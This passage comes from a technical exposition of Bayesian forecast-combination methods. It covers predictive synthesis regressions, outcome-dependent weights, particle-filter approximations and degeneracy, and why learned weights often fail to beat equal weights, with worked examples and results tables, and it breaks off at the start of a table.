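The intercept $\theta_{0,t}$ absorbs bias that the forecasters share, and the coefficient $\theta_{i,t}$ determines how far the combined forecast moves with forecaster $i$. The variance $v_t$ covers whatever error remains. If forecaster $i$'s distribution has mean $m_i$ and variance $s_i^2$, then for given coefficients the combined forecast has

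$$\text{mean}=\theta_0+\sum_i\theta_i m_i,\qquad \text{variance}=v+\sum_i\theta_i^2 s_i^2.$$

With an intercept of −1.5 and a coefficient of 0.5 on each of F and G, the combined mean is −1.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 2%. With $v=0.5$, the variance is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. The combined forecast then equals the true distribution, which no linear pool of F and G can match.

The coefficients need not be positive or sum to one. McAlinn and West see no reason to impose either constraint, because constrained weights cannot correct for forecasters who all overestimate. Coefficients of 2 on F and −1 on G would correct the mean without an intercept, since 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. But the variance would then be at least 4 + 1 = 5, which makes the forecast far too wide.

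The coefficients also account for errors that some forecasters share. If $M$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden values and $r$ is the vector of their covariances with the outcome, the best coefficients are $M^{-1}r$. For example, three unbiased forecasters might each have an error variance of 1. Two use nearly the same method, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while the third forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. A simple average has an error variance of 0.53. Giving the two similar forecasters weights of about a quarter each and the third about half lowers it to 0.49.

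This does not remove all shared error. If 100 forecasters' errors each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average forecast has an error variance of 0.505, slightly worse than the 0.5 from averaging two independent forecasters. No choice of coefficients can remove this shared error, but the regression can estimate a larger $v$, so that the combined forecast reflects the uncertainty.

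The coefficients follow a random walk from quarter to quarter, and a discount factor sets how fast they can change, much like the forgetting factor for weights. McAlinn and West fit the model by alternately sampling the coefficients given the hidden values and the hidden values given the coefficients. They repeat the whole calculation whenever a new outcome arrives, although sequential methods can avoid this.

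### Forecasting American inflation

McAlinn and West tested BPS on four simple models of American inflation. They trained the models and the combination methods on earlier data, then compared forecasts for the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014. The table gives total log scores relative to BPS, and the best single model is the one with the lowest squared error.

| Method | Squared error, 1 quarter ahead | Log score, 1 quarter ahead | Squared error, 4 quarters ahead | Log score, 4 quarters ahead |
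|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0598 | −8.6 | 0.4156 | −97.8 |
| BMA | 0.0617 | −9.0 | 0.4882 | −100.3 |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 0.0575 | −8.8 | 0.4275 | −80.5 |
| Equal-weight logarithmic pool | 0.0579 | −7.9 | 0.4275 | −97.8 |
| BPS | 0.0512 | 0 | 0.3686 | 0 |

For forecasts one quarter ahead, Bayesian predictive synthesis scored about 0.09 nats per quarter higher than the equal-weight linear pool. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the gain was 0.8 nats per quarter, mostly because the individual models' long-range forecasts were far too narrow. Bayesian model averaging had put nearly all its weight on one model before the test began, and that model turned out not to be the best of the four.

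The four-quarter result depends on a separate BPS model fitted to past four-quarter forecasts. When McAlinn and West ran the model fitted to one-quarter forecasts forward four quarters, its total log score was 85 nats below the equal-weight linear pool's. A correction learned at one horizon can therefore perform much worse than equal weighting at another.

These results probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat. McAlinn and West tried several priors and discount factors and chose among them for accuracy, although they report that nearby values led to the same conclusions. They also used inflation figures as revised by 2015, not those available when the forecasts would have been made. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the intercept, the drifting coefficients or the treatment of shared errors, and they acknowledge that this is an open question.

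### A baseline for the case where everyone is wrong

A regression moves the forecasts. Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, keep the linear pool's structure but add one more component, a *baseline* density $p_0$ that the analyst supplies. With constant weights, the combined forecast is

$$w_0\,p_0(y)+\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y).$$

The baseline represents the possibility that none of the forecasters is any guide to the outcome. It is usually wide, which limits the loss when the outcome is far from every forecast. Suppose F and G have half the weight each and inflation comes in at −1%, four standard deviations below F's mean and five below G's. Their pool's loss on this outcome is 9.6 nats. Giving 5% of the weight to a normal baseline with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points reduces the loss to 6.2 nats. Scaling the other weights down to 95% of their original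 values to make room for the baseline adds at most 0.05 nats to the loss on any outcome.

A wide baseline limits the damage from a shared bias but does not remove the bias. The regression has a similar safeguard in its intercept and error term, which, according to *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023), allow the true model to lie outside the set. In that paper's version, these terms amount to adding a standard benchmark model of inflation to the forecasters and estimating its parameters at the same time as the weights.

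### Weights that depend on the outcome

Some forecasters are good at describing ordinary outcomes and others at describing extremes. A constant weight must compromise between these roles. Johnson and West instead let a forecaster's weight vary with the hidden value. In the simplest version, where each weight depends only on that forecaster's own hidden value, the combined forecast is

$$w_0\,p_0(y)+\sum_i w_i(y)\,p_i(y),$$

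so one forecaster can dominate the middle of the distribution and another its tails.

The same device can discount a forecast that looks unreasonable. In one example, the analyst expects a forecast centred on zero with a variance of 1, and initially gives the forecaster half the weight. A confident forecast centred on 1, with a variance of 0.1, reduces that weight to 30%. If the forecast is centred on 2 instead, the weight falls to 8%, and the baseline gets the rest. The weights can also depend on the other forecasters. Johnson and West reduce a forecaster's weight at values far from what the others suggest, to favour consensus, but also at values very close to it, because agreement may only be herding.

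A test of BPS used 100 days of euro exchange rates from late 2016, with one simple model as the baseline and three more as forecasters. BPS did about as well as equal weights and slightly worse than BMA, whose point error was 1.4% smaller. One of the simple models beat all three combinations. The models were similar and the record was short, so there may have been little to gain, but the result shows that more flexible pooling doesn't always improve forecasts.

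#### When Gaussian weights go flat

The weight functions Johnson and West use are built from Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curves. The basic form is

$$w_i(x_i)=q_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the value at which forecaster $i$ has the most weight, $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve, and the caps $q_i$ sum to one. The baseline gets whatever is left.

Matano and Irie found that the estimated curves can become so wide that the weights are practically constant. The formula causes this. Suppose one forecaster should have all the weight for negative outcomes and another for positive ones. Each forecaster's weight is capped, and the two caps sum to one, so at least one of them gets too little. Narrowing one forecaster's curve moves weight to the baseline, not to the other forecaster. If the baseline is very wide, giving it more weight lowers the score,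 so the best-fitting curves are nearly flat. By Matano and Irie's concentration result, more data only moves the posterior closer to those curves.

In an example where positive outcomes vary more widely than negative ones, the best Gaussian weights had an expected log score of −1.957, compared with −1.958 for constant weights and −1.824 for the true density. Giving the baseline the same mean and variance as the outcomes improved the score to −1.829, but the baseline then had 58% of the weight, so most of the combined forecast no longer came from the forecasters.

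They propose *softmax* weights instead:

$$w_i(x)=\frac{e^{\eta_i(x_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{\eta_j(x_j)}},$$

where $\eta_i$ is a straight line or a quadratic in $x_i$, and the 1 in the denominator belongs to the baseline. There are no caps, and when one forecaster's score falls, all the others gain in proportion. Matano and Irie also correct each forecaster, by subtracting an estimated bias from the hidden value and adding some noise.

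The table compares average log scores in the earlier lopsided simulation, where the forecasters' centres were also wrong.

| Method | Corrects bias? | 10 outcomes to learn from | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized linear pool | No | −2.209 | −2.097 | −2.069 |
| Separate weights for each region | No | −2.080 | −1.907 | −1.846 |
| Gaussian weights | Yes | −1.995 | −1.905 | −1.828 |
| Softmax weights (straight line) | Yes | −1.960 | −1.868 | −1.821 |

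With 1,000 outcomes, this method beat the optimized linear pool by 0.24 nats per outcome. The Gaussian weights were nearly constant, so nearly all of that gain must have come from correcting the forecasters. The softmax weights added less than 0.01 nats. But separate weights for each region did almost as well without any correction, so flexible weights can partly make up for uncorrected bias. Matano and Irie ran each case only once, which makes the smallest differences unreliable.

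They also applied the method to a single expert's forecasts of takings at two cinemas. For each programme, the expert gave a median, two quartiles and two "astonishing" extremes. They treated each of the five numbers as a separate forecaster who gives one value with certainty, so the spread came from the correction. Softmax weights scored better than a normal curve fitted to the five numbers, by about 0.02 nats per programme at one cinema and 0.11 at the other. The gains are small and the tests covered only 26 and 21 programmes, but the example shows how BPS can use forecasts from people who report a few quantiles instead of a full distribution.

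### When forecasters come and go

The methods so far assume that every forecaster answers every time. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters since it began, but over half do not participate regularly. The usual practice is to average whatever answers arrive, which is the same as dropping the missing forecasters and rescaling the remaining weights.

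When a forecaster misses a round, rescaling the remaining weights can change the pooled forecast even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose three forecasters give inflation distributions centred on 2%, 2% and 3.5%, each with a variance of 1. Their equal-weight pool has a mean of 2.5% and a variance of 1.5. If the third forecaster skips the next round and the others repeat their answers, the mean falls to 2% and the variance to 1, which looks as if forecasters now expect lower inflation and are more certain about it.

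*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the regression form of Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) to cases where some forecasters don't always answer. It treats each missing forecast as a hidden value, which the analyst infers from the forecasts the others gave.

Suppose forecasters F and K each have a coefficient of 0.5. K is expected to forecast 3.5% when F forecasts 2%, and to move by 0.8 points for every point F moves. This quarter F forecasts 2.5% and K gives no forecast. The estimate of K's missing forecast is then centred on 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.9%, so the combined forecast is 3.2%. Dropping K and rescaling would give 2.5%. The calculation is equivalent to moving 80% of K's coefficient to F, which raises F's to 0.9, and adding 0.95 to the intercept. If K's forecasts were unrelated to F's, K's whole contribution would go into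 the intercept. The combined forecast also has a wider distribution because K's forecast is estimated.

A newcomer has no record, so the analyst must assume a distribution for the starting coefficient. The method then adjusts the intercept, the other coefficients and the remaining variance so that the combined forecast, averaged over the newcomer's possible forecasts, is the same as it was before the newcomer joined. Johnson and colleagues tried average starting coefficients of zero and of an equal share, and also tried using a returning forecaster's last value. The results were very similar.

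#### Results from the European Central Bank survey

The study used the 16 forecasters with the most answers among those with enough early history. The first 42 quarters, from 2000 to mid-2010, provided the methods' starting data, and the test covered year-ahead inflation over the next 57. In the table, point error is the root mean squared error divided by the equal-weight figure.

| Method | Point error | Total log score relative to equal weights |
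|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, missing answers dropped | 1.00 | 0 |
| Equal weights, last answer carried forward | 1.03 | −8.5 |
| Equal weights, forecaster's own average filled in | 1.05 | +2.2 |
| BPS adapted for missing answers | 0.92 to 0.93 | +32 to +33 |

The log score gain is large, at nearly 0.6 nats per quarter, but it wasn't steady. BPS fell behind at times in the middle of the test and recovered during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, when it shifted weight sharply to the intercept. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one unusual episode. Year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters also overlap, so the 57 quarters contain only about 14 separate years.

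The improvement in point error depends on the assumed correlation between every pair of hidden values, which is 0.99 for the results in the table. At 0.5 the results were much the same, but at zero the point error was 13% to 16% worse than with equal weights, while the log score gain stayed around 30 nats. Adding four more forecasters also reduced the improvement in point error to between 1% and 4% in most versions.

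The study can't separate the effect of handling missing answers from the effects of BPS's other advantages. The competing methods had no intercept and no way to correct a shared bias, and ordinary BPS was left out of the comparison because it needs a complete panel. Johnson and colleagues also tested weights based on past squared errors, but they report that method's point error inconsistently, as 13% worse than equal weights in one table and the same in the other. Their BPS method also doesn't model why people skip rounds, which may matter because the forecasters who answered less often tended to have larger errors.

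### What the corrections cost

A linear pool of 16 forecasters has 15 free weights, while the regression has 17 coefficients and a variance, all of which drift over time. Describing how the forecasters' answers move together takes another 120 correlations, which is why Johnson and colleagues set them all to a single number. With 1,000 forecasters, there would be 499,500 correlations.

Estimating biases and shared errors requires past outcomes. The simplest correction subtracts a forecaster's average past error. If the errors vary around the true bias with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent errors is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the correction reduces the expected squared error only if the bias is larger than that. The bias must exceed about $0.14\sigma$ after 50 outcomes, or $0.58\sigma$ after three. A prior that pulls the estimated bias towards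 zero limits the harm from overcorrecting, but then the size of the correction depends largely on the prior.

The analyst also has to choose the synthesis function. Johnson and West don't claim to have found an ideal one, and they expect different analysts to prefer different forms. Forms that look similar can give different results. In the cinema data, the Gaussian version gave most of the weight to the baseline and the softmax version did not. Matano and Irie report that their results depended critically on the priors for the softmax coefficients. An analyst with a long record of forecasts can compare several choices by their log scores, but one with a short record has to rely mostly on judgment about how the forecasters go wrong.

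## Approximating the weights with particles

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) needs no approximation, because Bayes' rule updates each forecaster's single weight with one multiplication and one division. A computer can update the weights of 1,000 forecasters in a fraction of a second, and forgetting and fixed share are nearly as fast.

Mixing proportions are harder to compute because the posterior is a distribution over whole sets of shares. With two forecasters, the exact answer still takes little computation, because the likelihood after 50 outcomes is a polynomial with 51 coefficients. With ten forecasters, it has about 12.6 billion. If the shares drift, as in dynamic pools, the analyst must also average over every path the shares could have taken. Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) adds a hidden value for every forecaster in every period.

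In these cases analysts replace the exact posterior with a large random sample from it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces the sample as a long chain, in which each value is generated by randomly changing the previous one. Matano and Irie fit their outcome-dependent weights this way. But when a new outcome arrives, the chain has to be rerun on the longer record. A particle filter, also called sequential Monte Carlo, updates the existing sample instead.

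### The algorithm

A particle is one possible set of weights for the forecasters. Its *importance* is the share of the posterior probability it represents. The basic filter works as follows.

1. Draw $M$ sets of weights from the prior, and give each an importance of $1/M$.
2. When an outcome arrives, compute the probability that each particle's pool gave it.
3. Multiply each particle's importance by that probability, then rescale so that the importances $W_1,\dots,W_M$ sum to one.
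4. Compute the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}W_m^2}.$$

5. If it is below a chosen threshold, resample: draw $M$ particles with replacement, with probabilities equal to their importances, and reset every importance to $1/M$.
6. Move the particles slightly, so that copies of the same particle become different, and return to step 2 for the next outcome.

The forecast for the next outcome uses the average of the particles' weights, with each particle counted according to its importance. The effective sample size is $M$ when all the importances are equal and 1 when one particle has all the importance.

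Here is one round with four particles and the forecasters from the running example, A (30%) and B (80%). The event does not happen.

| A's share in the particle | Pool's forecast | Probability given to "no event" | New importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.167 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.222 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.278 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.333 |

The average share of A rises from 50% to 56%. The exact answer with a flat prior is 59%, so four particles give a roughly correct answer. The effective sample size is 3.8, which is high enough that resampling isn't needed.

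If the filter resamples anyway, the chance that all four particles survive is only 8%. A typical draw might contain the 40% and 60% particles once each and the 80% particle twice. The average share of A is then 65%, although there is no new data. Because resampling adds noise, most filters resample only when the effective sample size is low.

The move step depends on whether the shares drift or stay constant. If they drift, each particle takes its own random step, so two copies separate at once. If they are constant, the filter proposes a small change to a particle and accepts it with a probability that depends on the posterior. Suppose the filter proposes moving one copy of the 80% particle to 70%. The 70% share gave the outcome a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for the 80% share, so with a flat prior the filter accepts the change with probability 0.55/0.60, or 92%. After 500 outcomes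 the comparison involves all 500, so each move takes longer to compute as the record grows.

### Particle degeneracy and weight concentration

Weight concentration is a property of the exact posterior. Given the outcomes and the model, one forecaster should have nearly all the weight. Particle degeneracy is a numerical fault in which a few distinct particles carry all the importance weight and no longer represent the posterior.

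Concentrated weights and degenerate particles can each occur without the other. If 10,000 different particles have equal importance and all give A between 98% and 99% of the weight, the weights are concentrated but the approximation is sound. If one particle has all the importance and gives A 60% of the weight, the particles are degenerate but the weights are not concentrated.

Degeneracy is easy to mistake for concentration. Suppose two forecasters always give identical forecasts, so no outcome can favour either of them. If they start with equal weights, exact BMA keeps each weight at one half. Now suppose a particle filter approximates these weights with 100 particles, 50 labelled with each forecaster. The filter resamples after every outcome by making 100 independent draws (*multinomial* resampling), and it has no move step.

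In the first round, the number of particles with the first forecaster's label has a standard deviation of 5. The split may then be 55 to 45, and the next round draws from that split. A label that disappears can never return. On average, only one label is left after about 139 rounds, and a chart of the weights would show one forecaster's weight rising to 100%. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage takes over a small population by chance.

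The effective sample size measures only how unequal the particles' importances are, not whether the particles differ. Here the importances are equal in every round, so it stays at 100 even when all 100 particles are copies of a single ancestor.

Extreme weights can also come from the model itself, and an analyst may mistake them for a computational error. BMA's near certainty about A after 500 days is exact, so better sampling won't change it. To get less extreme weights, the analyst would have to change the model, for example by treating the weights as mixing proportions.

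#### Preventing degeneracy

*Systematic resampling* removes much of the unnecessary noise. The filter lays the particles end to end on a line, each with a length equal to its importance, and picks the particles at $M$ evenly spaced points from a random start. A particle with importance $W$ then gets $MW$ copies, rounded either down or up. In the four-particle example, the 60% and 80% particles always survive, and the 20% particle survives with probability 67% instead of 52%. In the example with labels, every particle gets exactly one copy, so the labels never drift.

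Systematic resampling can't help when the importances really are very unequal. Move steps then matter more because they create new values instead of copying old ones. Using more particles also helps, but only in proportion to their number. With 1,000 particles, the labels would take about 1,390 rounds on average to reduce to one. A filter can also solve part of the problem exactly, which leaves fewer unknowns to sample.

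The most useful check is to repeat the whole run with the same outcomes. In the label example, each forecaster would win about half the runs. Exact BMA weights can also settle by chance on one of two equally wrong forecasters, but that chance comes from the outcomes, so every sound run would have the same winner.

| Check | Weight concentration | Particle degeneracy |
|---|---|---|
| New random numbers, same outcomes | Same forecaster leads, with about the same weight | The leader or its weight may change |
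| Many more particles | Little change | Weights may change a lot |
| Number of distinct particles | Can be large | Small |
| Log scores computed directly for other sets of weights | Clearly worse | May be just as good |

The last check needs no simulation. Anyone with the forecasts and outcomes can add up the log scores of two pools, one with the shares that the filter chose and one with a different set, and see whether the filter's choice scores higher. This is worth doing even if repeated runs agree, because they can all miss the same region if the prior rarely produces particles there. For weights that drift, a long MCMC run on the full record is a better comparison than any fixed set of shares.

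### Why many forecasters are hard

Suppose a filter draws values of A's share from a flat prior and never moves them. After 500 days, the posterior is so narrow that the effective sample size is about 16% of the number of particles. This is tolerable for one unknown share. With ten forecasters, there would be nine unknown shares. If the outcomes narrowed each one as much, the effective sample size would be 0.16 to the ninth power of the number of particles, or less than one in ten million.

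Resampling and moving the particles along the way reduces this loss, because the particles follow the posterior as it narrows. But a move that improves one forecaster's share may worsen another's. In a large pool, most random changes make the forecast worse in some respect, so the filter either takes tiny steps or rejects most proposals.

The prior also limits which weights the particles can cover. With a flat prior over the weights of 1,000 forecasters, the chance that a draw gives any forecaster more than 5% of the weight is less than one in a billion billion. If one forecaster should get a fifth of the weight, no realistic number of draws from this prior would include a set of weights that gives them that much.

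Short records cause much less trouble. After the three days in the earlier example, 89% of the particles from a flat prior over A and B would still be effective. Three yes-or-no outcomes rarely make the particles' weights very unequal, so with 1,000 forecasters and three outcomes the choice of prior is a bigger problem than the sampling.

Masuda and Irie (2023) report in *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* that computational demands have limited work on large pools to two approaches. *Shrinkage priors* pull most of the coefficients towards zero unless the data support them. Clustering reduces the number of unknowns by grouping similar cases. If an analyst sorts 1,000 forecasters into five groups and weights the members of each group equally, the filter has only four free shares to estimate, but it cannot learn which forecaster is best within a group.

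Clustering also changes the prior. In the earlier pool of 1,000 forecasters, replacing the flat prior over individuals with one over the two groups raises the 30% group's share after three days from 50% to 60%. This increase comes from the new prior, since grouping the forecasters adds no evidence.

### Sampling only the hidden values

McAlinn and West's version of BPS has two sets of unknowns: the forecasters' hidden values and the drifting coefficients of the regression. If the hidden values were known, the rest would be a standard regression with exact updating formulas. Masuda and Irie therefore sample only the hidden values, a technique called Rao-Blackwellization. Each particle is a history of hidden values for all the forecasters, together with the exact distribution of the coefficients given that history.

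Each quarter, their filter takes four steps:

1. Resample the histories according to their importance.
2. Extend each history with new hidden values, drawn from the forecasters' latest distributions.
3. Set each history's importance from the density that its regression gave to the actual outcome.
4. If the effective sample size is below a threshold, discard all the particles and run MCMC on the whole record to get new ones.

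The fourth step is necessary because resampling eliminates old hidden values and the filter, which only adds to a history, never replaces them. After many quarters, most surviving histories share the same few ancestors, and the coefficients depend on those early values too.

Masuda and Irie tested the filter on American inflation up to the end of 2022, with four simple models as the forecasters. They used 10,000 particles and a threshold of 500. An ordinary update took 0.56 seconds on a laptop. Recomputing everything by MCMC took 116 seconds at the start of the test period in 1990 and 364 seconds at the end, because there was more data by then. The filter needed five full recomputations in 183 quarters, and the whole calculation took 21 minutes. Recomputing every quarter from 1990 would have taken almost nine hours at those speeds.

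To measure accuracy, they compared the filter with a much longer MCMC run at every quarter. The last column below shows the difference in total log score over the 132 test quarters. Zero means the filter matched the MCMC run.

| Threshold | Full recomputations | Total time (minutes) | Difference in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | −2.4 |
| 250 | 2 | 9 | +1.2 |
| 500 | 5 | 21 | +1.3 |
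| 1,000 | 9 | 41 | −0.7 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 105 | 0.0 |

These differences are all smaller than 0.02 nats per quarter. The aim is to reproduce the reference, so a positive difference isn't an improvement. Masuda and Irie found no clear relationship between the threshold and the accuracy, and recommend choosing the threshold by trial and error.

Without the recomputations, the filter failed even with 100,000 particles. Its coefficient estimates became biased, and it tended to understate their uncertainty. The errors built up slowly for years, then grew sharply in the second quarter of 2021, when inflation jumped. All four models had given the jump a very low probability, so only the few particles that happened to allow for it kept any importance. A filter is therefore most likely to degenerate when its users most want to know how the weights should change.

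The exact calculation also forecast poorly in 2020–2022 because the four models and the regression's coefficients were all slow to adapt, which better sampling could not fix. But the faster filter made it practical to run 35 versions of BPS with different speeds of adaptation and choose among them by their recent log scores. This took about five hours and improved the forecasts, especially during the burst of inflation.

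### A filter for drifting weights

Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2012), in *Time-varying Combinations of Predictive Densities using Nonlinear Filtering*, designed their filter for pools in which every model may be wrong. Each forecaster $k$ has a hidden score $x_{k,t}$ that takes a random step every period, and a softmax formula turns the scores into weights:

$$w_{k,t}=\frac{e^{x_{k,t}}}{\sum_j e^{x_{j,t}}}.$$

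The outcome then follows a normal distribution centred on the weighted average of values drawn from the forecasters' distributions. This resembles the BPS regression, but the weights must be positive and sum to one, and there is no intercept to correct a shared bias. The constraints on the weights rule out the exact formulas that Masuda and Irie use, so the filter has to sample the weights themselves.

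In one simulation, 100 outcomes came from a simple time-series model with a long-run mean of 0.25. The pool contained this model and two others, with long-run means of 0.375 and 0.56. The true model's weight soon went to one. Billio and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with new data and new random numbers for the filter, which is good evidence that degeneracy did not cause it.

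They then removed the true model, and one of the two wrong models still received nearly all the weight. This is reasonable in principle, because both models forecast too high. But according to the text, the weight went to the model with a mean of 0.56, which is further from the truth. Either the paper mislabels the two models or the filter gave the most weight to the worse one. The only sign that the true model was missing was a larger remaining error.

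When all three models had the same long-run mean, the weights stayed highly uncertain, whether or not the true model was in the pool. In a related experiment, adding each model's recent squared errors to the movement of the scores brought the true model's weight close to one, even when another model had almost the same mean.

### Rewarding forecasters who disagree

Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, extend this filter with a term for how much each forecast differs from the others. For point forecasts $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_K$, the diversity of forecaster $k$ is

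$$d_k=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_k-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_{i,j}(\hat y_i-\hat y_j)^2}.$$

The diversities sum to one. If three forecasters predict inflation of 2%, 2% and 3.5%, their diversities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The hidden scores then follow

$$x_{k,t}=\theta_{0,t}+\theta_{1,t}\,x_{k,t-1}+\theta_{2,t}\,d_{k,t}+\varepsilon_{k,t}.$$

Billio and colleagues' basic filter corresponds to $\theta_0=0$, $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$. Luo and colleagues let the three coefficients drift between −1 and 1 and estimate them with the same particles. Diversity can use forecasts several periods ahead, so they describe it as information about the future. But it contains no future outcomes, and an outlying forecast gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong.

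#### When the true model is in the pool

Their first simulation used the same three models with long-run means of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.56, and the first model generated the data. The table reverses the sign of their log scores so that higher scores are better.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.060 | 1.37 |
| Second model | 0.145 | −2.86 |
| Third model | 0.318 | −32.95 |
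| Older filter | 0.064 | 0.79 |
| Filter with diversity | 0.063 | 0.95 |

Both filters moved nearly all the weight to the true model, and the one with diversity did so faster over the first 20 periods. Its log score was better by 0.16 nats per outcome.

The positions of the three models may partly explain this. At their long-run means, their diversities are about 0.38, 0.17 and 0.44. The diversity term slightly favours the worst model over the true one, but it strongly penalizes the second model, which lies between them and is the true model's closest rival. If the middle model had been the true one, the outcomes would have had to outweigh that penalty.

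#### When no model is true

The second simulation is closer to the M-open case. The outcomes came from

$$y_t=0.5\,y_{t-1}+\frac{25\,y_{t-1}}{1+y_{t-1}^2}+8\cos(1.2(t-1))+\varepsilon_t,$$

and each of the six candidates had some part of this formula wrong. The last column is the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Lower is better.

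| Forecast | What differs from the true process | Root mean squared error | Average log score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 15 in place of 25 | 8.08 | −10.66 | 5.05 |
| Model 2 | Fraction uses the value from two periods ago | 8.47 | −3.99 | 4.90 |
| Model 3 | A different fraction | 8.87 | −8.34 | 5.64 |
| Model 4 | No fraction; an extra lag and a larger cosine term | 9.79 | −9.00 | 6.58 |
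| Model 5 | No fraction; full weight on the last value | 9.71 | −6.13 | 6.01 |
| Model 6 | 30 in place of 25; no separate term for the last value | 10.11 | −4.32 | 6.69 |
| Older filter | | 7.74 | −2.98 | 4.46 |
| Filter with diversity | | 7.55 | −2.53 | 3.98 |

The older filter put most of the weight on model 1 and very little on the others. Luo and colleagues write that it "mistakes one candidate as the true model". Model 1 had the smallest squared error but the worst log score of the six. Model 2 had the best log score and the best ranked probability score, yet the older filter gave it almost no weight. With the diversity term, model 1 still had the most weight, but model 2 came second with a substantial share.

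The older filter models outcomes as normally distributed around the weighted average, so it favours weights that bring this average close to the outcomes and does little to penalize model 1 for being overconfident. The concentration on model 1 could therefore be a genuine feature of the posterior. But degeneracy could also explain it, since Luo and colleagues don't report effective sample sizes, repeated runs or a comparison with MCMC for this experiment.

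Both filters beat every individual model, mostly because their forecasts were wider and not because of the weights. A normal distribution centred on model 1's forecasts, with a standard deviation equal to its actual typical error of 8.08, would have an average log score of −3.5. Widening model 1's forecasts in this way therefore accounts for about 7.2 of the 7.7 nats by which the older filter beat it. The diversity term added another 0.45 nats per outcome.

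Luo and colleagues chose the coefficients' starting values by searching for the best ranked probability score, and they do not mention using separate data for this search. When they started the coefficients on past scores and diversity at zero in the first simulation, the diversity coefficient stayed close to zero. The reported advantage over the older filter may therefore come partly from tuning the starting values.

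#### The oil-price test

They also combined five models of the real price of oil, using 1,000 particles and monthly forecasts from 1992 to 2024. One month ahead, the best single model, equal weights, and BMA all had a root mean squared error of 2.24, compared with 1.51 for the older filter and 1.34 for the filter with diversity.

A 40% reduction in error is surprisingly large for a weighted average of five forecasts whose individual errors were all at least 2.24. The order of the steps in the printed algorithm may explain it. The algorithm updates and resamples the particles with each month's outcome before computing its prediction for that month. If the experiments followed this order, both filters used information that equal weights and BMA did not have, and the filters' simulation scores would also be too good. The comparison between the two filters is less affected, because both would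 have had the same advantage.

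## Whether learned weights beat equal weights

Learned weights are worth computing only if they forecast better than equal weights, and often they don't. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, cite studies from 1992, 2003 and 2009 in which the simple average was competitive with more sophisticated methods and often hard to beat. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. It is puzzling because any method that learns weights could choose equal ones, so the best weights can't do worse. But an analyst has to estimate the best weights from past outcomes, and errors in the estimates can reduce accuracy by more than better weights would improve it.

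### The cost of estimating weights

Suppose ten forecasters predict a quantity, with unbiased and independent errors. Five have an error variance of 1 and the other five a variance of 2. The simple average has an expected squared error of 0.150. The best weights give each good forecaster twice as much as each poor one, which lowers the error to 0.133.

An analyst who doesn't know the variances can look for the weights that would have predicted the last $T$ outcomes with the smallest squared error, requiring only that they sum to one. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected squared error on the next outcome is

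$$0.133\times\frac{T-1}{T-N},$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasters, here ten.

| Past outcomes | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.373 | 0.150 |
| 20 | 0.253 | 0.150 |
| 50 | 0.163 | 0.150 |
| 82 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 200 | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.150 |

Learned weights beat equal weights only after 82 outcomes, or more than 20 years of quarterly forecasts. With nine or fewer outcomes, the analyst can always find weights that fit the whole record perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights will predict the next outcome well.

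Learned weights need more outcomes to match equal weights when all the forecasters share some error. If a common shock adds 0.5 to everyone's error variance, no weights can remove it, so the best weights still gain only 0.017. But the shock makes the record noisier, which raises the number of outcomes needed to 352.

*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* divides the expected squared error into three parts: noise in the outcome, the squared bias of the pooled forecast, and the variance that comes from estimating the weights. Equal weights have none of this variance. Other restrictions on the weights can reduce it without removing it.

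Two forecasters might have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are then 129% for the better forecaster and −29% for the other. With 20 outcomes, the estimated correlation could easily be off by 0.05. An estimate of 0.95 would change the weights to 188% and −88%, and an estimate of 0.85 would change them to 105% and −5%. If the analyst rules out negative weights, the better forecaster gets 100% in all three cases. This rule raises the lowest possible error variance only slightly, from 0.98 to 1.00.

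A cruder method ignores correlations and weights each forecaster by the inverse of their past mean squared error. In the ten-forecaster example, where the errors are independent, this method roughly matches equal weights after only 20 outcomes. Su and colleagues warn that even these weights can be unstable when data are limited.

### Twenty forecasters and twenty outcomes

The same trade-off appears with whole distributions and the log score. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2022), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, simulated 20 forecasters with a record of 20 outcomes and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. Each forecaster saw a noisy signal of the long-run component of the quantity being forecast and reported a normal distribution centred on the forecast that the signal implied. All the signals were equally good in one scenario, while in the second, half the forecasters had signals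 with five times as much noise.

| Method | Equally good forecasters | Half much noisier |
|---|---|---|
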